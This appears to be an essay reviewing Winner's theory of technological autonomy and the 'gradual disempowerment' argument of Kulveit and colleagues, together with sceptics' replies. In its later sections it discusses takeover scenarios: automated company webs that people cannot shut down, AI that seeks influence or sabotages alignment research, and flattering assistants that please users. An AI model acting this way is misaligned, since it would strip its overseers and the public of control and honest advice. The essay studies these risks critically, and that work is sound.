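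When a system has done its job, its staff may look for a new mission that suits what they can already do. After landing astronauts on the Moon, NASA needed a reason to continue, so it proposed a space shuttle, a new kind of short-hop aircraft, colonies on asteroids and flights to several planets. Winner heard the same argument for all these unrelated projects, that the country must not break up its aerospace team. Defence contractors could make a similar case for a bomber the nation might not otherwise need, because Boeing or Lockheed needed the contract and Seattle or Los Angeles needed the company. BASF had looked for work in much the same way when it went from ammonia to methanol and then to petrol.

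A company can also cultivate the needs it serves, through advertising and product design. Winner refuses to call such needs false, because a man who says he must have an automatic garage-door opener really wants one. But if the seller helped to create the want, satisfying it is weak evidence that the seller serves an independent public. Winner anticipates the objection that people's needs have always depended on their society and its tools. He answers that professionals now deliberately manipulate needs far more than in any earlier period. This is plausible, but he does not measure the increase.

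If growth still slows, the people running a system can find or create a crisis that seems to call for expanding the system. They need not lie, because they hold most of the information and can choose what to publicise. The crisis can be a threat or a shortage. Winner writes that when Congress lost interest in new weapons, the Department of Defense could produce intelligence of a "gap" in just the right place. This worked best when the armed forces of two countries could each cite the other as a threat. Gas, oil and electricity shortages served the same purpose in the 1970s. A shortage might be real, but outsiders rarely knew enough to ask what had caused it or whether there was another remedy.

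Power companies combined the last two patterns when they spent millions advertising electrical luxuries while warning of an energy crisis. Winner calls this "double reverse adaptation". The pricing and forecasting tools at the invented power company together have much the same effect.

### Technocracy without an elite

Winner thinks it hardly matters who is in charge of a large system, because any intelligent official with accurate information would face the same necessities and make much the same decisions. Senators and voters can see without engineering training that people in a region want jobs and reliable power. Officials look realistic when they give the system what it requires, and they risk a blackout if they refuse. Winner therefore thinks researchers have looked for the wrong thing in studying technocracy. Because the word usually means rule by experts, they have looked for engineers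 and planners in positions of power and, according to him, found mixed evidence.

A large system can reshape the ends it was built for without anyone understanding the whole system, and Winner thinks no one can understand it. A presidential panel that examined the Department of Defense in the late 1960s often could not find out where important decisions had originated or who was responsible for them.

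Winner's main test case is the Soviet Union, where a revolution replaced the owners of nearly everything. Lenin wanted workers to run the factories. He also wanted electrification and the Taylor system, an American method of timing and standardising factory work. Half a century later, Soviet industry and military power had grown enormously, but workers still did not run the factories. Winner concludes that the demands of large-scale technology were an important reason, though he also mentions war, economic crisis, factional conflict and the personalities of the leaders.

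The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lenin was enthusiastic about the Taylor system. In 1918 he wrote that the new republic must adopt whatever was valuable in it "at all costs". The outcome may show that the rulers already wanted heavy industry more than workers' control, rather than that building heavy industry changed their goals.

The histories of London's electricity and of IG Farben also count against Winner. London kept its small electricity companies separate against its engineers' advice, and Bosch and Krauch took opposite sides over the Nazi regime. Winner could fairly reply that this independence made Londoners' electricity expensive. But then merging the companies would have been cheaper, not necessary, and people can disagree about whether cheaper electricity is worth the loss of independence.

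Sometimes the only evidence that a system can't be stopped is an expert's word. On 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II heard that Britain might keep France neutral, and he ordered his army to stop its advance to the west. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of staff, told him this was impossible because the railway timetables had taken a year to prepare. Winner offers this as an example of a system that its commander could not stop, but he adds that the historian Barbara Tuchman found evidence that the army could have halted. If she was right, it mattered a great deal who was chief of staff, because someone else might have given the kaiser a different answer. An official whose planning software reports that there is no alternative to a new power station would be in the kaiser's position, unless someone independent could check.

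### The break with Ellul over the state

Ellul expected technique to lead to control from a single centre. He argued that separate electricity networks join up because separation is costly, and that other industries consolidate for similar reasons. Eventually somebody has to coordinate these large systems, and he thought only the state could do it. He therefore predicted an all-powerful state run by a small technical elite.

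Winner accepts much of this but thinks the last step contradicts the rest. If the managers of large systems try to control whatever they depend on, they will also resist state control, and by then they will have the money and political influence to succeed. He therefore expects power to be spread among systems for energy, transport, defence and so on. Their managers will ask the state for help without giving it control, so influence will run from the systems to the state.

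On this view, a reforming government can't solve the problem by taking over the centre, since it would face the same systems and requirements. But Winner's version leaves more room for conflict than Ellul's. A coal railway company and a gas pipeline company want different things from the legislature, and a politician who can play one against the other has some freedom. Political scientists already describe ordinary interest-group politics this way, which raises the question of what Winner's theory adds.

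### Lobbying or reverse adaptation?

Winner says that his patterns are not universal, that goals sometimes govern means in the traditional way, and that he has not measured how common either is. He suggests calculating how much of the US federal budget, or of annual consumer spending, fits each description. That would be harder than it sounds, because a new bomber could count as serving a defence goal under one description and as providing work for idle engineers under the other.

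Several of Winner's examples need no special theory of technology. Standard Oil fought pollution laws because they would have cost it money. Lockheed paid millions in bribes to officials in Japan and the Netherlands because it wanted to sell aircraft. Marxists would add that a ruling class has passed off its own interests as technical necessities. Winner replies that his theory supplements these explanations rather than replacing them, a position he repeats in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1986). This is sensible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since its defenders can use one of the other explanations for whatever it fails to explain.

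The two accounts differ over what should happen once a purpose has gone. In the mid-1880s, the manufacturer Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on moulding machines for his Chicago factory. Winner reports that they made worse castings at a higher cost than the old process. But unskilled workers could run them, so McCormick could get rid of the skilled moulders who had organised a union. After three years the union was broken and the company abandoned the machines. McCormick kept the equipment only as long as it served his goal. In reverse adaptation, the equipment and staff should outlast the goal and acquire a new one, as Winner thinks happened at NASA.

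The two explanations also differ on who would support a project. If lobbying explains a new bomber, the votes for it would come mainly from legislators whose districts would build it or who took the manufacturer's money. If Winner is right, many legislators with nothing to gain would also vote for it because they see no realistic alternative, and support would survive changes of government. Researchers could compare how legislators with and without something to gain vote on the same weapon, but they would have to allow for those who believe, perhaps correctly, that the country needs it.

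Refusing to meet a claimed requirement also provides evidence of whether it is real. If it is, the people who refuse should suffer, perhaps through blackouts, whereas if it is a bargaining position, the main loser should be the company that wanted to expand. The Pacific Northwest managed without four of its five planned nuclear plants, so what had looked like a requirement was largely a bad forecast. However, governments seldom refuse in order to test a requirement, and when they give in, nobody learns what would have happened if they had refused.

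The absence of a plot supports Winner's argument much less than it might seem to, as his own example of the tomato harvester shows. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that cut the cost of harvesting by $5 to $7 a ton, and plant breeders supplied a tougher, less tasty tomato that could survive it. Each machine cost more than $50,000, which only large farms could justify. The number of growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had gone. Winner cites two scholars who concluded that the developers had no wish to concentrate the industry. Yet he also observes that research at such universities had favoured large farming businesses for decades, so those businesses' interests could have shaped the machine without anyone conspiring. To separate the effect of the machine from the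 effect of those interests, researchers could study a region where the same harvester arrived but large growers had no influence over research. If small farms disappeared there too, the machine's price and size would be the more likely cause.

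## Gradual disempowerment: institutions that no longer need people

The executives and officials in Winner's account manipulated people because they needed them. A utility had to persuade households to buy its electricity, and an aircraft maker needed workers to build its bomber and legislators to vote for it. Kulveit and colleagues ask what would happen if companies and governments no longer needed people because AI could do the work and perhaps most of the buying.

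Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud published this argument in January 2025. In the outcome they call gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in one role after another. This can happen without any AI system seizing power. Most earlier writing about AI catastrophe dealt with sudden takeovers, but two scenarios were similar to this one.

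### Two earlier scenarios

The first, *What failure looks like* (2019) by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, starts from the fact that trial and error works only for goals that someone can measure fairly quickly. A campaign can try out many messages and keep the ones that win Bob's vote, but it can't use this method to help Bob work out whether the candidate would bring about the kind of society Bob wants.

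Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects measurable goals to crowd out goals that are hard to measure. A police force that has to reduce complaints may begin by preventing crime, then hide its failures, and eventually intimidate the people who complain. For a while, officials can notice this and choose a better measure. But as the system grows more complicated, they need machine learning to do this too, and it also needs a measurable goal. Christiano doubts there would be a single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer for some time.

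American intelligence staff made a similar mistake without AI when they counted wrecked bridges in North Vietnam. In the second half of Christiano's scenario, some AI systems learn to seek influence for themselves. He expects both halves if researchers fail to make AI do what its users intend. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if the researchers succeed.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes a scenario that depends more on competition. Software companies sell an assistant that recommends business decisions, and managers soon find that it can direct the staff without their help. Another version writes software, including upgrades to the assistant. Within a few years, machines can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. Most people who lose their jobs get generous severance pay, and the average quality of life rises in almost every country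 because goods are cheap.

Competition then pushes companies to automate. Those that do can undercut the rest, driving companies that keep human workers on principle out of business. Automated companies also prefer to deal with one another because they get faster answers. If a contract takes twenty rounds of offers and a human manager needs a working day for each reply, the deal takes about a month, while two automated companies could finish it in a morning.

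Critch and Russell describe a "production web" of automated companies that come to trade mainly with each other. It includes companies in materials, construction, utilities and freight, along with factories whose robots can build almost anything. The web still sells cheap goods to everyone else, but it no longer needs anything from companies outside it.

By then, auditors cannot follow the transactions, and even the companies' boards are unsure whether the companies serve people or just placate them. When people realise that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, they already depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot safely shut them down. At worst, the companies use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines do not.

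Critch told this story earlier, with three variants, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In the first, managers are the first to automate their jobs, and the new companies bypass banks. In the second, engineers automate their jobs first. In the third, banks automate to keep up with the new companies. All three end the same way because the pressure to produce more cheaply does not depend on who takes which step. On this view, correcting the AI at one company would achieve little unless somebody also reduced that pressure.

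The production web is not a pure case of drift, though. The companies' software learned its goals by imitating business leaders, and nobody could inspect what it had learned, so some of it may well be misaligned agents. Critch and Russell also attribute the public's failure to act largely to the slowness of the change, which is a weak explanation given that people had plenty of money and free time.

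### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues extend the worry from companies to governments and culture. They also try to explain why these institutions serve people in the first place. Kulveit and colleagues make six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well on the whole, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly by steering them deliberately, and partly because the institutions cannot run without human work and thought.
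3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward results that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one institution spreads to the others.
6. If several go wrong together, people could permanently lose their influence over the future, and possibly the means to stay alive.

The third claim depends only on people no longer doing the work, so it would hold even if AI did every job exactly as people do it now. The fourth depends on AI doing the job better. Duvenaud gave an example of this claim to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers. Many people regret the time they spend watching short online videos. The creators know they are producing clickbait, but they lose viewers if they switch to something longer and more educational. Giving each creator a perfectly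 obedient AI would not solve this problem and would probably make the clickbait more effective.

### Why being needed may matter more than having a vote

Explicit control is deliberate steering, such as voting, regulating, striking or choosing what to buy. Implicit alignment is how much an institution serves people because it cannot work without their labour, taxes or consent.

Striking is a form of explicit control, but it works only if the employer loses money when workers stay home. Voting also depends on people's work, even though a ballot counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. An election changes a government only if officials, police and soldiers accept the result, and they can refuse to work for a president who has lost and will not leave. If machines did their jobs, whether the result took effect would depend on whoever controlled the machines.

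This dependence is a good reason to think implicit alignment matters more than explicit control. Kulveit and colleagues add that people struggle to see how much they benefit from implicit alignment because they have never lived without it.

Duvenaud said in the 80,000 Hours interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He argued that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three hundred years because economies grew fastest when people were free, owned property and ran their own lives.

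That remark is too strong. Slave owners needed their slaves, and the North Korean government needs farmers and soldiers. Duvenaud cites that government as one its people would have replaced if they could. Being needed protects people mainly when they work better if they are educated, healthy and free to change jobs. It protects them much less when others can get the work out of them by force. If so, the argument depends mostly on skilled jobs, and AI could weaken implicit alignment long before it replaced every cleaner and bricklayer.

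### The economy

According to Kulveit and colleagues, consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and workers receive about 60% of the country's income. The two figures overlap because people pay for much of their spending with their wages. Most companies therefore have to attract people both as customers and as employees.

In *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), Kulveit objects to a reply economists often give, that comparative advantage will always leave people some work. In their reasoning, a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because each hour she spent typing would be an hour away from surgery. Kulveit argues that this assumes a worker cannot be in two places at once. An AI surgeon could start another copy of itself to do the typing, and the secretary could then charge no more than the copy costs to run. Kulveit notes that the theory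 would still be literally true if wages fell below a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage. At the American federal minimum, that is less than a tenth of a cent an hour.

Even at that wage, employers might not hire people. Duvenaud points out that companies would not want to hire twelve-year-olds for a dollar an hour even if it were legal, and he expects them to eventually see adults the same way, as unreliable and more trouble than they are worth. Investors would then have less reason to pay for universities and training, which would leave people even further behind.

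Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. When it is relative, people's share of influence shrinks, although they may be richer than before. When it is absolute, they can no longer secure what they need.

In an economic model by Restrepo (2025), once computers can do all economically valuable work, growth comes from adding more of them, and labour's share of GDP falls towards zero. But wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, which may be well above zero. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and workers get 60. If output grows to 10,000 units and workers still get 60, they can buy as much as before, but their share falls to 0.6%, and few companies would put much effort into serving them.

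Workers who owned shares in the machines could replace lost wages with profits. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that this protection is more fragile than it looks. He compared such owners to the English aristocracy, who had land and political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. He admitted, though, that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people would not keep collecting a small share of the machines' income forever.

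He expects relative disempowerment to become absolute through scarcity. People might live in luxury for a long time, until they had to compete with machines for land or energy. Suppose a family's income grows by 2% a year while the economy and land prices both grow by 10%. After thirty years the family's income is 81% higher, but its plot costs more than seventeen times as much. If the government taxes land by its value, the family may have to sell unless someone in power wants to protect it by exempting family homes.

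### Culture

What people in power want depends partly on their culture, in the broad sense that includes beliefs and customs as well as art. Until recently only people could create culture and pass it on, so a way of life that did its followers enough harm tended to die out with them. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that, as he tells it, believed in neither violence nor sex. (A crusade against them also had a lot to do with their disappearance.)

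AI could remove this limit. It can already write stories and hold conversations in which people form opinions, and AI systems might in future pass ideas to one another with no person involved. Beliefs harmful to people could then spread even without healthy people to pass them on.

Relative disempowerment in culture would mean that people still made music and argued about politics, but AI produced most of what anyone noticed. Absolute disempowerment would mean that the prevailing culture became hostile to people. Duvenaud imagines officials who consider it selfish for one family to occupy an acre when computers on the same land could run millions of minds the officials think more deserving.

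Two of the six, Douglas and Duvenaud, have since worked with staff of the AI company Anthropic to look for early signs of lost influence in individual conversations. In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), they used software to rate 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Anthropic's assistant, Claude, looking for ones that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgment, or take over decisions that ought to reflect their own values. The most common severe problem, the potential for false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some people asked Claude for romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

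Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm. This somewhat supports the claim that AI will pursue bad rewards more effectively, since a company that trained its AI on these ratings would partly be training it to do harm. The share of such conversations in user feedback also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell why. They mostly could not see what users did afterwards, and single conversations are poor evidence of whether a culture has drifted.

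### The state

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government would lose much less by ignoring everyone else. The nearest existing comparison is oil-rich states that hardly need to tax their citizens.

Automating the army and the civil service would also remove people who can refuse an order. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that someone who declares himself president on the radio today still has to convince a lot of soldiers, and that anyone who knows a soldier can call and ask what is going on. With a robot army, that person would need only administrator access to the machines.

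Duvenaud also expects governments to find unemployed citizens troublesome. If everyone lived on a state benefit, campaigning for a bigger one would be the only way to get ahead, and people would have plenty of time to do it. He thinks this would make politics so unstable that people would eventually lose control of the government. But millions of voters with free time and a direct interest in the budget might also watch the government more closely than busy workers do, which could help them keep control of it.

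Relative disempowerment by the state could look like good government. Hospitals would be excellent and elections would be on time, but the laws would be so complicated that neither voters nor ministers could change them without relying on AI. In absolute disempowerment, the state would stop protecting people or begin to treat them as an obstacle.

### How the losses spread

People who lose influence in one area will usually try to make up for it in another. If wages disappear, they will want the state to tax the owners of the machines and pay everyone an income. This might work, but their livelihoods would then depend on controlling a government that no longer needed their labour or taxes. Owning property would not free them from this dependence. As Kulveit observes in *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, a property right is often just a row in a database, and it has value because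 the state enforces it.

If people doubt that they can control the state, they can rely on culture and hope that officials keep believing that people matter. But AI may be shaping those beliefs by then. Each remedy therefore depends on another institution, which may be weakening for the same reasons.

Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the money on lobbying and on winning over the public, and friendlier laws and attitudes then make them richer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the economy, the state and culture each had a 20% chance of failing people. If the three were independent, all of them would fail together less than 1% of the time. If the first failure raised the chance of the second to 60%, and the second raised the chance of the third to 60%, the figure would be about 7%. This is why the claim that failures spread from one to another matters so much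 to the argument.

Later writers disagree about where disempowerment would start. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that it would start in culture, where people form the values they use to govern everything else. As evidence, it says that social media recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. It cites only one work for this, from 2014, which is thin support for such a large claim.

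Keeping control of one institution could also help people keep control of others. People who kept control of the state could use it to protect their incomes, then use that money to support newspapers and campaigns. AI advisers might warn them of trouble and help them organise. Duvenaud called such advice the biggest reason for hope, but he doubted that governments would let ordinary people have AI that was good at organising anti-government protests. He was unsure which forces would win in the long run.

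### What the argument adds to Hughes and Winner

Hughes and Winner studied systems that became very powerful but still needed people. Insull had to find customers for his off-peak electricity, and IG Farben could not make petrol without chemists. Winner remarked that he voted for Consolidated Edison every time he switched on his typewriter, but he could have left it off, and if enough New Yorkers had done the same, the company would have had to respond. The same boycott would put little pressure on a utility that sold most of its power to automated factories.

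In reverse adaptation, a system's managers reshape what the public wants because they need people as customers or voters. If they needed neither, they could leave people's wants alone and stop meeting them. The public would then see less advertising and worse service.

The argument also weakens Hughes's main reason for denying that large systems become autonomous, which was that they include people, who can change their minds. If AI did most of the work, a system would have far fewer people who could object or resign. Its debts and equipment would still push it in the established direction, so it might keep much of its technological momentum while losing one check on it.

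The older theories have much stronger evidence. Hughes worked from company records and could check what managers had done. Kulveit and colleagues describe a condition that has never existed, in which economies and states need almost no one.

### How the claim has changed

The six presented a second version in July 2025 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. Its title, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, is blunter than the first version's, but the central claim is almost the same. They still write that the process "could" lead to an effectively irreversible loss of influence.

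In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in August 2025, Duvenaud said that gradual disempowerment would most likely go on for a while, perhaps until much of the military was automated, and that a coup or some other fast loss of control would probably follow. He explained that the paper's point was that people could end up in much the same position without any such event. According to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, where doom means the destruction of much of what humanity values. That estimate is not limited to gradual disempowerment.

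Kulveit's 2026 essay considers AI systems that own capital and have preferences of their own, so that their spending counts as consumption. This helps explain who would buy an economy's output if people had little money. But it gives up a striking part of the original argument, that things could go badly wrong even if AI only did what people asked.

Sharma and colleagues add an earlier stage. People will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI working alone. Such teams could win by being more efficient, even if their human members had stopped using their own judgment. Work could then move away from human values while plenty of people still had jobs, so the change might not show up in employment figures.

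### The weakest steps

The argument starts with the claim that institutions serve people fairly well today. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions whether they do so well enough for the rest of the argument to follow, since people can correct a drifting institution only if it still responds to them. Kulveit and colleagues can accept that institutions are often bad, as long as they would be worse if they did not need people. But the worse institutions are now, the less of their behaviour implicit alignment can explain.

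The claim that competition forces everyone to automate is also more convincing for software companies and factories, whose customers can go elsewhere, than for legal monopolies. An electric utility with a legal monopoly has no rival to undercut it, and its regulator could require human operators and add the cost to customers' bills. The same is true of many water companies and railways. Competition would affect them indirectly, for example if a country with cheaper automated power attracted industry away from its neighbours, so governments would have more time to decide whether to automate.

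Another objection, which Tom Davidson raises in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that without misaligned AI the loss of control need not reach all of humanity. If AI systems do what their owners ask, somebody is still giving the orders. A small group might keep control while most people lost it, which would be terrible for most people but differs from the outcome in the paper's sixth claim.

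The hardest claim to establish is that people would lose control permanently. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that handing decisions to AI is not by itself permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to overrule it, the means to replace it and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to show separately how each realistic way of regaining control would fail. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect that taking back control would become expensive, but people sometimes pay a high price for control, as Londoners did for their parish electricity companies. A grid company could probably rehire most of the operators it dismissed last year, but after forty years it might not find anyone who knew how to train new ones.

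## The sceptics: people and their interests remain in charge

Sceptics think that theories predicting a system will escape human control don't adequately explain what happens to the people who run it. Some historians argue that owners and officials made the decisions that other historians attribute to a system's momentum. Other sceptics expect whoever owns AI to keep control of it. Some think that handing decisions to AI could be good for people, and others doubt that the public ever had the control it is said to be at risk of losing.

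### Decisions that look like momentum

The historian David Noble thought that talk of technology as a force hid the people who profited from it. His *Forces of Production* (1984) describes how American factories automated their machine tools after the Second World War. General Electric built a prototype of record-playback, in which a machine recorded the movements as a skilled machinist made a part, then repeated them. Industry instead adopted numerical control, in which programmers write the movements as code, usually in an office. Noble argued that record-playback would have worked, and that managers preferred numerical control partly because it took decisions away from the machinists.

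Schatzberg (2014), in *Counterfactual History and the History of Technology*, defends this way of arguing. He thinks a historian who says things could have gone differently should look for plans, prototypes or products that people took seriously at the time. His example is the aeroplane. By the mid-1930s, makers of fast military aircraft had switched to metal, though wood had not reached its limits. A few engineers kept working with wood and new synthetic glues, and by 1937 they had prototypes in moulded plywood. When aluminium ran short during the war, de Havilland built the wooden Mosquito, one of the most successful combat aircraft of the period. Schatzberg concludes that the industry had chosen metal partly because it associated metal with progress.

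At the invented power company, Noble would ask who chose the forecasting tool's penalties and who made money from the plants that followed. Calling the result momentum excuses those people. Board minutes might show that growth had been company policy all along.

### Believing in inevitability

Believing that technology cannot be stopped may also help make it unstoppable. Allen and Hecht, who edited *Technologies of Power* (2001), a collection of essays on how people build their own authority into technical systems, wrote that technology may not drive history, but influential people believe that it does, and this belief has real consequences. The historian G. Pascal Zachary opens *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) with their remark.

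Zachary's example is the letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, warning President Roosevelt that a nuclear chain reaction could lead to extremely powerful bombs. The letter helped to start the Manhattan Project, which set out to build the bomb before Germany did. The scientists were right that such a bomb was possible, but they built it out of fear of losing a race to Germany, which never made a sustained effort to build one.

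Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, see the same danger in predictions of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match or surpass people at many different tasks. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that people would stop at nothing to be first to build superintelligent machines, because the advantage would be so great. Fisher and Severini reply that if such AI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believe it is, and that doubt would give governments and companies more room to choose.

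Past forecasts give reason to doubt predictions about technological growth. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal output and expected technological progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. People who expected growth to slow have also been wrong. Theodore Modis, who fits levelling-off curves to all kinds of trends, once estimated that internet use would settle at around 72%, but in the United States it is now about 92%.

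The sceptics' argument does not depend on AI being weak, since a government could decide not to let even an extremely capable AI plan the grid. The critique shows that the pressure comes from people, but they may not be able to remove it individually, because a belief that many competitors share is hard for any one of them to give up.

Winner has a more general answer. In *Autonomous Technology* he accepts that "Who governs?" is an important question but thinks it crowds out another, "What governs?" He believes that any competent official would take much the same steps. If so, replacing Noble's managers would achieve little, because their successors would face the same loans and customers. Winner also follows Galbraith in describing large companies as run by trained specialists, but he admits that he cannot settle whether they do so only with the owners' permission, within limits that nobody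 needs to state.

Winner later complained that theories of choice are good at reconstructing past decisions but "distinctly impotent" about current ones. Zachary quotes this complaint and thinks it still holds 25 years later, since politicians of all kinds talk about putting guardrails around AI as if it had arrived from outside. Schatzberg concedes part of the point, saying that people often do not seriously consider alternatives, especially once a technology is entrenched. Hughes said much the same about mature systems.

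Noble's objection is therefore compatible with a weaker thesis, that large systems narrow people's choices and some people gain from this. The objection would refute the stronger thesis wherever a system changed direction soon after owners with different interests took over. If the new owners kept building what the old ones had built, Winner's question would be the better one.

### Davidson: the owners stay in charge

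The researcher Tom Davidson accepts that AI may do all the work, but he denies that everyone would lose power as a result. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from a couple of days' reading, he finds accounts of gradual disempowerment convincing only if they involve either misaligned AI or a small group of people who end up with most of the power.

Davidson first argues that if AI systems earn no wages, everything the economy produces goes to the owners of capital, who are people. They can have AI invest for them, so they don't need to be clever to keep up. He also considers what would happen if AI systems did earn wages. Anyone can copy a program, so copies would compete until their pay barely covered the cost of their computing power, and they could save almost nothing. If their pay stayed higher than that, governments could tax it. For example, if AI systems earned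 60 of every 100 units of income, a 60% tax on their earnings would raise 36 units. Added to the 40 units people already had, that would give them 76.

Davidson makes a similar argument about culture. AI may write most of the songs and political commentary, but people with money will decide which succeed. He grants that some of this work will exploit their weaknesses, as short videos already do. But he argues that those who fall for it will visibly do badly and lose status, while those who choose things that help them flourish will do well, and others will copy them.

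At the top, Davidson counts two dominant countries and a handful of leading AI companies, which he thinks a few dozen people control. With obedient and truthful AI, these people would know that they were about to lose power, and very few of them would have to agree to prevent it. They would also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose each of two countries gets 3 units of benefit a year if both hold back. A country that breaks the agreement gets 5 in the first year, but only 1 in each later year because its rival stops holding back too. After two years it has 6 units, the same as if it had kept the agreement, and after three it has 7 instead of 9. The calculation fails if a single year's lead is enough to win for good, which many people in an AI race fear.

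Davidson suggests that, at worst, leaders could sit in a bunker while their AI systems competed, then come out and control whatever those systems had won. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. One of Kulveit's co-authors objected that this comparison is too strict a test, since a danger can deserve attention without being as likely as the worst ones. If the others had a 20% chance, this one would have a 2% chance.

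### What a king owns

In his reply to Davidson, Kulveit first disagrees about the meaning of "aligned". He agrees that disempowerment requires misalignment if "aligned" means that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, but he thinks people could still lose control if it means only that AI does what its developer wants and approves of. Davidson answered that if AI met even this lower standard, he would be much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

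They also disagree about whether formal power continues to give people actual control. Kulveit points to the British tax authority, which descends from bodies that have collected customs in the monarch's name since about the thirteenth century. Early kings had considerable say over the taxes and could spend the money. The present king has hardly any say, though the department still bears his name. Human shareholders might end up in the same position, with income arriving in their name but little influence over how it is earned or used.

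Another participant in the discussion pointed out that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed and James II was deposed, and later British monarchs found it wise to give way. On this reading, history looks more like a takeover by force than a gradual slide. But persuasion played some part. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who was wittier than any writer on the aristocrats' side. AI could supply wit cheaply to every side, so people might be able to afford good arguments for their own side even if they controlled only 1% of the spending on culture.

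Kulveit doubts that buyers control culture, because culture shapes what they want to buy. His example is anonymous Twitter users who live on what the site pays them for posts. He thinks they influence what Elon Musk believes, although Musk has more than ten million times their wealth. Davidson replied that people would own the AI systems that produced culture, and that ideas which damage a powerful person tend to reduce that person's power. Kulveit's co-author answered that people already produce clickbait for money, and that companies would own most of these systems.

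Capital ownership also has practical limits. The same co-author noted that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Others in the discussion replied that such rules would restrict AI systems at least as much as people. The rules would concentrate wealth among the few people with access, as Davidson predicted.

If Davidson is right, some people would remain in control, but most people would be no safer. He agrees that states may stop caring about citizens whose labour they do not need, and that this could happen without anyone plotting to seize power. A household whose electricity company no longer needed its custom would be badly placed whether or not a few shareholders were still in charge. The remedies would differ, though, because people can sue, tax or vote against an owner, or try to break up a company, but they have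 no one to bargain with if nobody directs the system.

### Davidson's case for the other side

Davidson then tried to make the best case for the view he doubts. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, with hundreds of smaller firms adapting their products. The AI does not seek power but is not fully aligned, and companies that use it freely do better than those that hold back.

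People then adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. Some decide that AI systems deserve resources of their own, and some become successionists, who think it would be good for AI to replace humanity. Others say they don't care what happens in twenty years. Few customers want an assistant that challenges these beliefs, so companies sell flattering ones. Sensible people disapprove of AI companies and start fewer of them, so their share of the wealth shrinks. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete must use AI that gives its owner a little of what it produces and spends more than 99% on things of no value to people.

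Leaders might fail to stop this because there would be hundreds of them, including officials whose job is to check one another. They would not expect to die, so they would have little selfish reason to act. They might also be unable to trust each other's machines. Before country A's AI could verify country B's, it would have to inspect B's code and training data. B would refuse in case A's AI passed on secrets, and nobody could prove that it wouldn't without inspecting A's AI first.

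Davidson found this coherent but thought such large cultural changes unlikely, partly because cultures often change when an older generation dies, and people in this future might live much longer. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that old people usually lose influence long before they die.

Davidson also doubts that AI would stay halfway between aligned and misaligned. Companies could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment research, each thinking more than a hundred times faster than a person. Fairly well aligned systems would improve their successors, while badly misaligned ones would sabotage the work, which is the older worry about AI that seeks power. He allows that AI might instead want only to score well on its tasks, and so neither help nor sabotage.

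Davidson also tried to tell the story with the technical problem solved. In this version, companies are able to make truthful AI but sell flattering AI instead, and then deceive themselves about it. A minority with truthful advisers might hold less than 1% of the world's wealth and lose every vote. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. Still, he thinks AI will have to be truthful wherever customers can check it, that this honesty may carry over to other subjects, and that companies' own staff will want truthful AI.

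His two versions suggest that the argument depends on whether advisers that warn people about their own long-term interests remain common and people listen to them. If so, Davidson's confidence looks reasonable. But if customers and governments reliably pay for advisers that leave the warnings out, solving the technical problem of alignment will not be enough.

### Shell games

Kulveit says that whichever institution he argues AI will weaken, people tell him another will make up for it. He calls this a shell game, after the street trick in which the pea is always under another cup. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but the same cause weakens the economy, the state and culture together.

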